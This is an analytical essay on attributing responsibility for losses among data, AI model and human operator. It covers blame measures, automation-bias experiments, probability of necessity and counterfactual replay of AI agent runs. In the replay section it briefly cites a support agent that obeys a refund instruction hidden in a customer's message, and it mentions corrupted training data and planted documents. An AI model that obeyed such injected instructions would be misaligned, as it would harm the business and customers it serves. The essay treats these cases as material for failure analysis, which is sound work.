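The analyst can also measure blame by what a person should have known. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor actually believed, but much higher if the doctor should have known the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

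This measure can be very low for someone who ignores a rare danger. If the operator reasonably believed that one request in a thousand was fraudulent, the degree of blame for skipping the call would be at most 0.001. A court deciding whether the operator was negligent would also consider how large the possible loss was and how little effort the call would have taken.

Judging people by their beliefs can also leave nobody responsible. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers considers two assassins, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither believes that his own shot makes the victim's death more likely, so neither is responsible under a test based only on that probability. In the waiver case, a manager who was sure that the model would clear the payment could make the same excuse. Beckers also holds people responsible when they could have reduced their own chance of causing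 the outcome without making the outcome more likely. The manager could have done this by withdrawing the waiver.

Qi and colleagues apply a standard of knowledge to the AI itself. They object that under Shapley values, whoever contributes more gets more blame, and this objection also applies to measures based on actual causation. They add that both kinds of measure rely on real-world probabilities rather than on what a responsible AI system ought to consider.

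One causal analysis covers a pipeline in which the AI asks a person for help only when it is uncertain. Under this analysis, an error is avoidable if a person working alone would not have made it, and responsibility lies with the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for requesting help. If the person would have made the same error, it is inevitable. Responsibility then lies with the person if the AI asked for help, and with the AI and the designer if it did not.

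The test used 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. A simple neural network stood in for the AI, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. Letting the weaker network decide the cases it was confident about lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors without referring the case to the stronger network, and 2 inevitable errors after referring it.

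The doctor is therefore responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors. The AI and the designer are responsible for the other 156, although asking for help would not have prevented 83 of them. Qi and colleagues defend this by arguing that an AI should always consider whether a person could help. That rule is sensible for designing a system, but using it to decide compensation would make a developer pay for losses that better conduct would not have prevented, which the but-for test normally rules out.

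The scheme also fits the payment case badly. Qi and colleagues assume that nobody reviews a confident decision, but the processor required a call-back even when the model had cleared the payment. They have no category for an operator who skips a compulsory check. If a clearance counts as a confident decision, the scheme assigns all responsibility to the AI and the designer, and none to the operator who broke the rules.

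### The operator's average share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that the 1/(1+k) formula is of limited use to system designers because it is calculated afterwards from one known set of actions. Their model instead estimates in advance how much a person will contribute on average. Applying it to autonomous weapons, they warn that a promise to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human's contribution is often small.

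The measure described earlier, H(A|M)/H(A), comes from this work. Suppose a model flags 10% of payments, and an operator stops 90% of the flagged payments and 1% of the cleared ones. The uncertainty about the operator's action is about 0.47 bits without the model's output and 0.12 bits with it. The ratio is about 0.26, so the output accounts for roughly three quarters of the uncertainty about what the operator does.

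The figure is the same for every payment, so it isn't enough to decide an individual case. An operator who scores 0 could still have cut the chance of the $900,000 loss from 80% to 2% by calling.

A low score can even result from the operator's own neglect. Someone who never makes the required calls will follow the model more closely than a colleague who makes them, and so appear less responsible. The score is better evidence against the deployer if it shows that nobody in the operator's position could have had much influence. Even then, Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the performance of the person and the machine is fully known and does not change over time, but fraudsters change their methods, which can change how well both perform.

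### Who chooses the variables?

A causal model's result depends on what the analyst includes in it. If the causal model of the early release leaves out the two variables for how the money left, the early release and the clearance look interchangeable, and each has degree 1/2, although the operator never read the clearance. A developer's expert could also treat the AI model's design as part of the background, which would leave only the processor's mistakes as possible causes.

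Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which values the variables can take. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which one company discharges 15 units of waste, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first company can only discharge 15 units or nothing, the second company's waste is not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. If the first company could also have discharged 4 units, the second company's waste is a cause, because its 13 units would then have raised the total from 4 to 17, which is enough to cause injury.

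Halpern does not consider this a defect. He argues that the dispute should be about which model describes the situation better, and that lawyers already argue about this informally. Different models can also serve different purposes. After a drunk teenager dies in a car crash, a road engineer may focus on the sharp bend and a politician on the drinking age, and both may learn something useful. Lagnado and colleagues add that once the analyst has chosen the variables, which equations are correct depends on how the world works.

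These replies work well for preventing accidents, where several lessons can be useful at once. They are less satisfying in court, where a judge has to decide who pays and each side can choose variables that favour it. But a formal model makes those choices visible, so the other side can point out what is missing.

A causal model's equations alone do not always determine what caused what. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. Most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire, but few would say the antidote saved the victim.

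Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore consider only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. If a patient stays ill because the assigned doctor forgot to treat him, this rule counts that doctor as a cause, but not the 99 others in the hospital who also did not treat him.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what people are supposed to do, and the two may conflict in the payment case. The processor's rules require a call-back, but its operators may usually skip it. The skipped call counts as a cause if "normal" means following the rules, but not if it means what usually happens, because making the call is then less normal than skipping it.

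Halpern concedes that an analyst could make almost any causal claim false by choosing what counts as normal, but he answers that psychology and law limit that choice. Legislation, contracts and the standard of a reasonable person show what should have happened. If a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the crash, not the belt. On this approach, the processor's written rule would probably matter more than its operators' habits, and the skipped call would remain a cause. But the analyst would then have to decide what the operator should have done before deciding what caused the loss, so fault and cause would no longer be separate questions.

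## Would the operator have erred without the model's wrong output?

Skipping the call-back helped cause the client's $900,000 loss, but the operator may have skipped it because the model had cleared the payment. If so, the developer's mistake contributed to the processor's. If the operator never called suppliers anyway, the clearance did not cause the omission. No one can observe what the operator would have done without the clearance, so the evidence comes largely from experiments in which researchers showed people wrong outputs and counted how often they followed them.

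### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias can lead someone to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem the system did not flag (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that both occurred with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring work. According to the report, people overlook signs of a mistake or assume the system's judgement is better than their own. The payment operator made both errors at once by acting on a wrong clearance and missing a fraud the model had not flagged.

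People may resist false alarms better than false reassurance. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme to interpret 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. The readers had caught a median of 71% of these cancers on their own, but caught only 39% with the tool. In another 14 cases, the tool marked something suspicious where there was no cancer. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, up from 21% without it.

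Every reader worked without AI first, so both changes could also have happened because the readers simply recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) gives some evidence against this, because eye tracking showed that the readers' visual search changed only when the tool was wrong. But the readers had little practice with the tool, and more experience could change the result in either direction.

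### Experiments with planted errors

In the best-known experiment on AI and automation bias, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

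Training does not remove the effect. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, they put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others.

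Those averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it. They include the three cases with unaltered advice, and only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors.

A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This does not clearly show that the nudge made them less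 biased, because the traffic light also gave them a second opinion on each case, and they may have scored higher because they had better information.

### Weaker and opposite results

Other studies found a smaller effect or none. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant.

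In routine screening, radiologists have also trusted AI too little. DOTmed, a medical trade site, describes a Stockholm trial of about 55,000 women in which an AI tool served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. The radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. If payment operators dismissed flags in the same way, a correct output would prevent fewer losses, so the model's failure to produce one would matter less.

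*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians in real clinics copied a chatbot's reports. Some physicians received a report about the patient before the consultation, and others did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two groups' notes apart, and their diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison covered all consultations, so it could easily have missed an effect that appears only when the report is wrong.

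### What makes people check less

Whether an operator accepts a wrong output depends partly on how much work it takes to correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the largest of these experiments, in which 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected made fewer rejections and accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In the payment case, too, questioning the clearance takes more work than accepting it, because the operator has to find a telephone number and call the supplier instead of clicking to release the money.

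Participants who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures than sceptical participants did. Beck and colleagues surveyed fewer than half of the participants about these attitudes and could not assign attitudes at random, so the link may have other causes.

The evidence is mixed on whether people check less when a system has usually been right. Bengio and colleagues write that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how participants handled the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to build or destroy trust. Hall quotes a radiologist who worries that people who have used a good tool for much longer may not notice when a software update makes it worse. An operator who has seen thousands of correct clearances is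 in a similar position.

Workload has less direct evidence behind it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the AI seemed to help doctors less after a busy two hours, but this could have been due to chance.

In several studies, less experienced people were more likely to follow a model's wrong output, though the groups were small. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 experiment in which the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. The least experienced readers followed the altered advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. The experiment had only six readers, two at each level of experience.

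The way a model presents its answer can matter more than the reader's experience. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave American radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses in three formats. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single answer repeated it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave the top answer in 63% to 80% of cases. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate was about 30%. The developer usually chooses the format, so some apparent weaknesses in the operator may result from the product's design.

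### The probability of necessity

To use these results for attribution, one has to ask how likely it is that a loss which followed a wrong output would not have happened otherwise. This is the probability of necessity, a measure that Judea Pearl defined for causal models. Under the assumptions discussed below, it equals

(loss rate with the wrong output − loss rate under the baseline) / loss rate with the wrong output.

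Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study gave wrong ratings 80.2% of the time after a wrong suggestion and 20.3% of the time after a correct one. The difference of 59.9 points is 75% of 80.2, so the wrong suggestion accounts for about three quarters of the errors that followed it. The table applies the formula to the experiments and to the payment case.

| Case | Baseline | Rate with the wrong output | Rate under the baseline | Probability of necessity |
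|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced | Correct suggestion | 80.2% | 20.3% | 75% |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced | Correct suggestion | 75.2% | 18.7% | 75% |
| Dratsch, very experienced | Correct suggestion | 54.5% | 17.7% | 68% |
| Taib, cancers the AI missed | No AI | 61% | 29% | 52% |
| Cusacovich, same error as the AI | No AI | 56.9% | 40.4% | 29% |
| Payment fraud | Correct flag | 80% | 5% | 94% |
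| Payment fraud | No model | 80% | 45% | 44% |

A claimant who must prove causation on the balance of probabilities needs a result above 50%, so the wrong output must more than double the loss rate. In the payment case, the choice of baseline decides whether the claimant succeeds, as it does under the but-for test.

The formula assumes that the cases with and without the wrong output are otherwise alike. For Dratsch and colleagues' figures, it assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder to rate than the other 28. A company's records rarely meet this assumption. A processor that compared losses after wrong clearances with losses after flags would probably overstate the model's effect, because models tend to miss the frauds that people also find hard to spot.

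The formula also holds only if a wrong output never prevents a loss. The 44% in the payment case is therefore correct only if all 45 requests in 100 that would end in a loss without a model are among the 80 that do so after a wrong clearance. This might not be true if some operators distrust the model so much that they check a cleared payment more carefully than an unscreened one. At the extreme, all 55 requests that would have ended safely without a model could be among the 80 losses, and the probability of necessity would be 55/80, or 69%.

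Without this assumption, the figure lies between 44% and 69%, and the client might pass the 50% mark even against the no-model baseline. The assumption is plausible for a clearance, which gives people a reason to check less. It is less safe for false alarms, since Taib and colleagues' readers made fewer mistakes when given false alarms than when working unaided.

An error also does not always lead to a loss. A radiologist can choose the wrong BI-RADS category without harming the patient, for example if a colleague corrects it. In the table, the medical figures measure mistaken judgements and the payment figures measure lost money.

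### A correct output or no model?

The two results for the payment case differ because a wrong clearance reassures the operator, which raises the loss rate from 45% to 80%, and also replaces a flag that would have lowered the rate from 45% to 5%. Comparing with the no-model baseline measures only the 35 points of false reassurance, while comparing with the correct-output baseline also includes the 40 points of missing protection.

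The client has a good argument for counting both. People buy a smoke alarm to be warned, and one that fails to sound doesn't do that, even if it leaves them no worse off than having no alarm. If the comparison were always with having no model, a safety product that did nothing could never count as causing a loss, however carelessly the developer had built it. The processor may also have given up other precautions because it had bought a fraud screen.

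The developer can fairly object that no model is always right, so a correct output is too strict a standard. Negligence law already uses a carefully built model as the baseline, and that model has its own error rate. In the payment case, such a model would have flagged the request. If experts could say only that it would have flagged 70% of similar requests, the probability of necessity would be 70% of 94%, or about 66%. That probability would fall below half if a careful model would have caught fewer than about 53% of similar requests. The developer would then escape liability because the fraud was hard to detect, which is a better reason than the processor's having been able to manage without a model.

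The developer might also point to the overall benefit of such models. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. That is a strong reason for a hospital to use the tool, but it doesn't help a woman whose cancer the radiologist missed with the tool and would have seen without it.

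The no-model baseline is better for deciding whether the model misled the operator, because it leaves out help that the operator never received. The operator's excuse fails narrowly, because the probability that the client would have kept the money without any model is only 44%. The client's claim that careless development caused the loss still succeeds, at 94%. Both results can hold because an operator who often releases fraudulent payments unaided especially needs a working fraud screen.

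It can be hard to measure how people would perform without a model. Cusacovich and colleagues did not let doctors use any other diagnostic aids, so their unassisted doctors may have made more mistakes than doctors normally do. Long use of AI can also weaken people's unaided skill. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. If the model has made the processor's operators worse at spotting fraud, a test of their unaided performance today will make the model look less harmful than it is. A fairer test would use records from before the processor installed the model, although other things may have changed since then.

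### Does a predictable lapse still count against the operator?

An operator can be negligent even if most people would have made the same mistake. The legal test is what a reasonable person would have done, and a common practice can be careless.

It matters whether the person could have noticed the lapse. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study fixed their eyes on points in the image 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Nobody could detect such a small change in their own behaviour. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts automation bias with fatigue, which people can feel. Blaming radiologists for searching a little less thoroughly means expecting them to control something they cannot perceive.

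The payment operator, by contrast, knew that nobody had made the telephone call the rule required. Call-back rules exist because records and screening models can be wrong, so a wrong clearance is a poor excuse for breaking one. The lapse should still count against the operator, and therefore against the processor as employer.

Automation bias is predictable, which also counts against the organisations involved. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls it well known that this bias can weaken human oversight, so a hospital can hardly claim to be surprised by it. Organisations can also reduce it. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's. The payment software could block a payment until someone had recorded a call. A processor that instead relied on a written rule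 it never enforced would share the fault.

One argument for holding individuals responsible is that it makes them more careful. In RSNA's account, Dratsch suggests that users who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, but the bonus was only £0.75. The prospect of losing a job might work better, but it would not help much with lapses that people can't notice.

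### From a group average to one operator

Even a reliable average does not identify which errors the wrong output caused. Suppose 100 operators each receive the same fraudulent request. If a clearance never prevents a loss, 45 of them would lose the money with or without the model, 35 would lose it only because of the clearance, and 20 would stop the fraud either way. The operator in the payment case is among the 80 who lose the money. If nothing more is known about the operator, the best estimate of the chance that the clearance caused the loss is 35 in 80, or 44%, but the true figure for a particular operator may be close to 0 or 100%.

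The experiments also may not reliably show how large the effect is at work. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of the suggestions after the training set. Errors that frequent might make people more suspicious than they would be of a tool that rarely fails, so the experiment could understate the bias. But it could also overstate the bias, because participants may have been less careful when no patient could be harmed. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade journal, notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so their results can't be used to calculate how often the radiologists would have erred without it.

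Planted errors may also differ from real ones in a way that favours the claimant. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case, which the participant would probably have judged correctly without it. A real model's mistakes are more likely to involve cases that people also get wrong. The studies by Taib and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues used errors that AI systems had made, and they give the two lowest probabilities of necessity among the experiments. Part of the difference comes from their no-AI baseline, but part may come from the harder cases. The payment case is similar, because an operator working without a model would also have faced the false entry that led the model to clear the payment.

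Evidence about the individual can be much stronger. In Pesapane's experiment, the readers judged some mammograms before seeing the AI's advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they then abandoned a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases with altered advice. A hospital that records first readings would have this kind of evidence whenever a patient sued.

The payment operator recorded no first judgement, but past behaviour may be nearly as useful. If the operator regularly called suppliers before the processor introduced the model, and still does whenever the model is out of service, the clearance probably explains the skipped call. If the operator rarely called in either situation, the clearance probably doesn't explain it. Even then, the client would still have a claim against the developer if the operator usually responded to flags.

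## Can the decision be rerun to show whether the data, the model or the operator failed?

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded decision with one element changed to see whether the outcome changes. It can often show whether the data or the model failed, but it works badly for testing whether the operator failed. An investigator can run the model again because its software still exists, but no one can observe what the payment operator would have done if the model had flagged the request.

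### How a replay works

The investigator first restores the model version, settings and input used in the original decision. In the payment case, the input has to include the supplier's record as it stood that day, without corrections made after the fraud. The investigator then reruns the decision with nothing changed. If the model now flags the payment, either the reconstruction is missing something or the output varies by chance, and the investigator has to find out which. After resolving any such difference, the investigator changes a single element, lets the rest of the process run forward and compares the results.

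A typical fraud screen always gives the same score for the same input, so one run of each version is enough. Large language models are less consistent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that one running on a provider's servers can answer identical requests differently even with its randomness setting at zero, because the results depend slightly on how the servers round numbers and group requests. The investigator then has to run each version many times and compare how often the loss follows. If it follows in 80 of 100 unchanged runs and in 5 of 100 changed ones, the change clearly matters. A single good result after a change would prove little, since 20 of the unchanged runs also ended well.

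### Swapping the input and the model

Two replays help separate data failures from model failures. In one, the investigator runs the same model on corrected input. In the other, the investigator runs a reference model, which represents what the developer should have supplied, on the original input. Shah's software can make both swaps in an AI agent's run, by replacing the information the agent received at one step or switching to another model from that step on.

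| Same model, corrected input | Reference model, original input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the payment | Clears it | The input was at fault, and a better model would have missed the fraud too |
| Clears it | Flags the payment | The model was at fault, and correct input would not have helped |
| Flags the payment | Flags the payment | The failure needed both the wrong input and the weak model |
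| Clears it | Clears it | Each defect was enough by itself, or the cause lies elsewhere |

A third run, which gives the reference model the corrected input, can resolve the case in the last row. If the reference model then flags the payment, each defect was enough by itself to cause the miss. If it still clears the payment, the fraud may have been too hard for either model to detect, or a setting that both runs shared may have caused the miss.

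The payment case belongs in the third row, because either correction makes the model flag the payment. Each company could therefore commission the test that suits it. The developer could truthfully report that its model flags the payment when the data is correct, and the processor could truthfully report that a better model would have flagged it despite the false entry. Together, the results show that the data and the model both failed, so it would be wrong to blame only one of them. Like the but-for test, the results do not show how to divide the loss between the two or whether the operator was also at fault.

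A replay of the software also shows only that the model would have flagged the payment, not how the operator would have reacted.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. If the processor's expert picks the best product on sale today, almost any older model will look defective. A fairer stand-in for the carefully built model would be several competing products that were available when the processor bought its own. If eight out of ten flag the request, that is good evidence against the developer, but if only two do, the fraud was probably hard to detect. Likewise, the corrected input should contain the entry that a careful clerk would have made that day, such as "not verified", rather than a note that the account belongs to a criminal.

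### Wrong input, flawed training data and wrong settings

People who blame "the data" may mean the input to a decision or the training data, which is the set of examples from which the developer built the model. The false entry was wrong input that the processor kept, and it affected this decision. A flaw in the training data can affect thousands of decisions, and the developer usually answers for it.

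The first swap test can make flawed training data look like wrong input. Suppose the developer had trained the model on old payments in which many frauds on "verified" accounts were labeled "legitimate". The model would have learned to rely far too heavily on the word "verified". It would flag the payment once the entry was corrected, so the processor's record would seem to be at fault. But the flawed training data would explain why one false entry was enough to get the payment past the screen. The reference model would show that the developer's model was weak, but would not show that the training data was the cause.

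Settings are easier to test. Suppose the model scores each request from 0 to 100, stops those above 70 and scored this one 62. If the developer had recommended a limit of 50, the investigator can see without a rerun that the higher limit let the payment through. A processor that had raised the limit to reduce false alarms would struggle to blame the model. A language model's settings include the deployer's written instructions, and testing those requires a rerun.

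A developer can test whether particular training examples caused an output by removing them, retraining the model and repeating the request. Training is partly random, so this test too must be repeated several times. It is practical for a small fraud model that trains in minutes, but far too expensive for a large language model. Researchers instead use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if an example had slightly more or less weight in training. These estimates can help an investigator find groups of examples worth inspecting, but they are often inaccurate for large models, and an output usually reflects small contributions from many examples. Training-data attribution can therefore support a claim that a type of data made a type of mistake more likely, but it can rarely prove that one example caused a particular loss.

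Deliberate tampering is a partial exception. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, distinguish failures that arise while a system is running from those caused by corrupted training data or planted documents. Methods for tracing such tampering look for the marks that attacks tend to leave. Xia and colleagues found these methods ineffective for ordinary failures, in which small missteps accumulate without a clear origin.

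### Finding the decisive step in an AI agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools such as databases and email. It may take a hundred steps, whereas a fraud screen produces one output per request. When an agent fails, the investigator has to find the step that led to the failure before asking whether bad information or bad reasoning caused the mistake.

Most research on this problem starts from the Who&When benchmark. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built it from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems and introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They defined an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and step in each case, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.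 The best automated method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Later methods score much higher. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, trace information back through a run to the step that first corrupted it. This separates the source of a false fact from the later steps that relied on it. They report finding the right step in 52% of failures among the automatically generated systems, although Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report 45.6% for the same method. Liao and colleagues' own method reaches 50% on those systems and 32.8% on a hand-designed system. It has a language model judge whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning anything, so these figures measure agreement with the experts' opinions.

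Such agreement is sometimes possible without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of simulated customer-service tasks, it matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the convention was to label the point where they did so. Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for a step after which success was impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed step, naming the last step worked hardly better than chance. On the two parts of another benchmark, Who&When, the best rule based on position alone scored only 12% and 16%.

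Shah's method reruns the agent instead of relying on labels. It keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, has the same model redo that step and continue the run, and repeats this many times to measure how much the share of bad outcomes changes. Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a fresh attempt still makes a clear difference. In the example of a support agent that obeys a refund instruction hidden in a customer's message, this is the step where the agent decides to give the refund, not the later step where it issues it.

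When two steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah also uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility between them. In an artificial test where the correct total was 0.91, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received almost nothing. All the validation used artificial processes with known answers, and the method does not yet cover tools with real side effects, such as those that move money. Resampling would also miss the fault in the payment case. If the screen always clears this request, redoing the step would show no effect, however badly the developer had built the model. To detect a consistent mistake, the investigator has to swap in something different.

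Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test how well AI models diagnose failed runs. The runs came from agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop whose earlier states the researchers could restore exactly. Thirteen AI models each read 62 failed runs and, for each run, named one step and a replacement action. Canale and Soulis made that replacement, let the original agent continue five times and measured how often it succeeded. They then subtracted the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent continued from the same step with its own original action.

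A rerun needs a placebo for comparison because agents sometimes recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. After adjusting for this, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant. There were five failures that no model could fix. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 17.1 points lower when it had to correct the last step than when it could choose which step to correct.

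One failed run shows that a plausible diagnosis can be badly wrong. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models each rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model instead changed the refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed all five attempts, although it succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original refund.

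The results come from a single simulated business, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred reliably, but a real loss may be a rare accident. A successful repair also does not necessarily show where a failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may work, and both corrections earn credit.

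These rules would give different answers in the payment case. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the earliest correctable error, which is the false entry in the record. Shah's rule selects the last point at which a fresh attempt could have helped, which is the operator's decision to release the money without a call. Canale and Soulis would accept a correction to the record, the model or the operator's decision. An engineer can choose whichever rule leads to the most useful repair, but a court given a report that names "the decisive step" needs to know which rule the report used.

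Changing one step at a time can also miss a cause. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that several errors often combine, so they count an uncorrected error that contributed to the failure even if fixing it alone would not have rescued the run. In the version of the payment case where any two of the three failures are enough to cause the loss, no single correction prevents it, and the investigator would have to change two elements together. Yeh and colleagues add that few real systems allow anyone to restore every step. Xia and colleagues warn that even where this is possible, one change can alter so many later instructions and tool results that repeated replays identify different steps.

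### Why the operator cannot be reset

A decision can be replayed only if the decision-maker can return to its earlier state. The payment operator cannot, because they remember the request and now know it was a fraud. They would call the supplier if they saw the same screen again. The operator can only guess what would have happened if the request had been flagged, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

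Outside experts have a similar problem, because people who know how something ended tend to find it more predictable than it was. Canale and Soulis found a comparable gap in one AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could use the whole run and the fact that the run had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it followed the same runs as they unfolded, without information about the outcome. Three other models showed no clear difference. Still, an expert who explains afterwards where the operator should have stopped has an easier task than the operator had.

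The best substitute is a group of other reviewers who do the same job and do not know the outcome. The investigator hides the fraudulent request among ordinary ones, shows some reviewers the wrong clearance and others a flag, and reproduces the original screen and time pressure. Suppose 32 of 40 reviewers would lose the money after the clearance and 2 of 40 after the flag. With groups this small, the true rates could plausibly be 65% to 90% and 1% to 17%. Even the least favourable combination gives a probability of necessity of 74%, well above the 50% that a claimant needs. The same experiment could not settle whether the loss would have happened with no model. If 18 of 40 reviewers lost the money without one, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from about 8% to 66%.

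Rerunning the decision with new reviewers shows how people in the operator's position behave, not how this operator would have behaved. The reviewers may also take more care because they know they are being studied. The test is more informative about the deployer. If most reviewers also skip the call, then the screen, the workload or the lack of enforcement probably explains the lapse better than the operator's character does.

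The operator's past override rate, or how often they rejected the model's output, describes the individual but is easy to misread. Someone who overrode 2 of 5,000 clearances may have been careless, or the model may have been right the other 4,998 times. The useful evidence is how the operator responded when the model was wrong, but there may be only a handful of such cases. A processor can create more by planting test requests among the real ones. For the skipped call, the investigator should count past calls rather than overrides, because an operator who called every supplier and heard each time that the change was genuine would never override a clearance.

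Timestamps are the most objective of the three but prove the least about what the operator was thinking. They can prove an early release like the one described earlier. They can also show that there was no time for a call, if the operator released the money six seconds after the clearance appeared. But a ten-minute gap could mean a careful check or a coffee break, and telephone records would help to tell which.

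### The records an investigator needs

All of these tests depend on records saved at the time of the decision. The table lists the main ones for a case like the payment fraud.

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the model received it, and the history of changes to the supplier's record | Running the model on the original and the corrected input, and tracing the false entry |
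| The model's version, settings, score and output | Restoring the model and testing the limit for flags |
| Replies from outside services, such as a company register | Repeating the run after those services have changed their data |
| The developer's training data and build records | Retraining the model without suspect examples |
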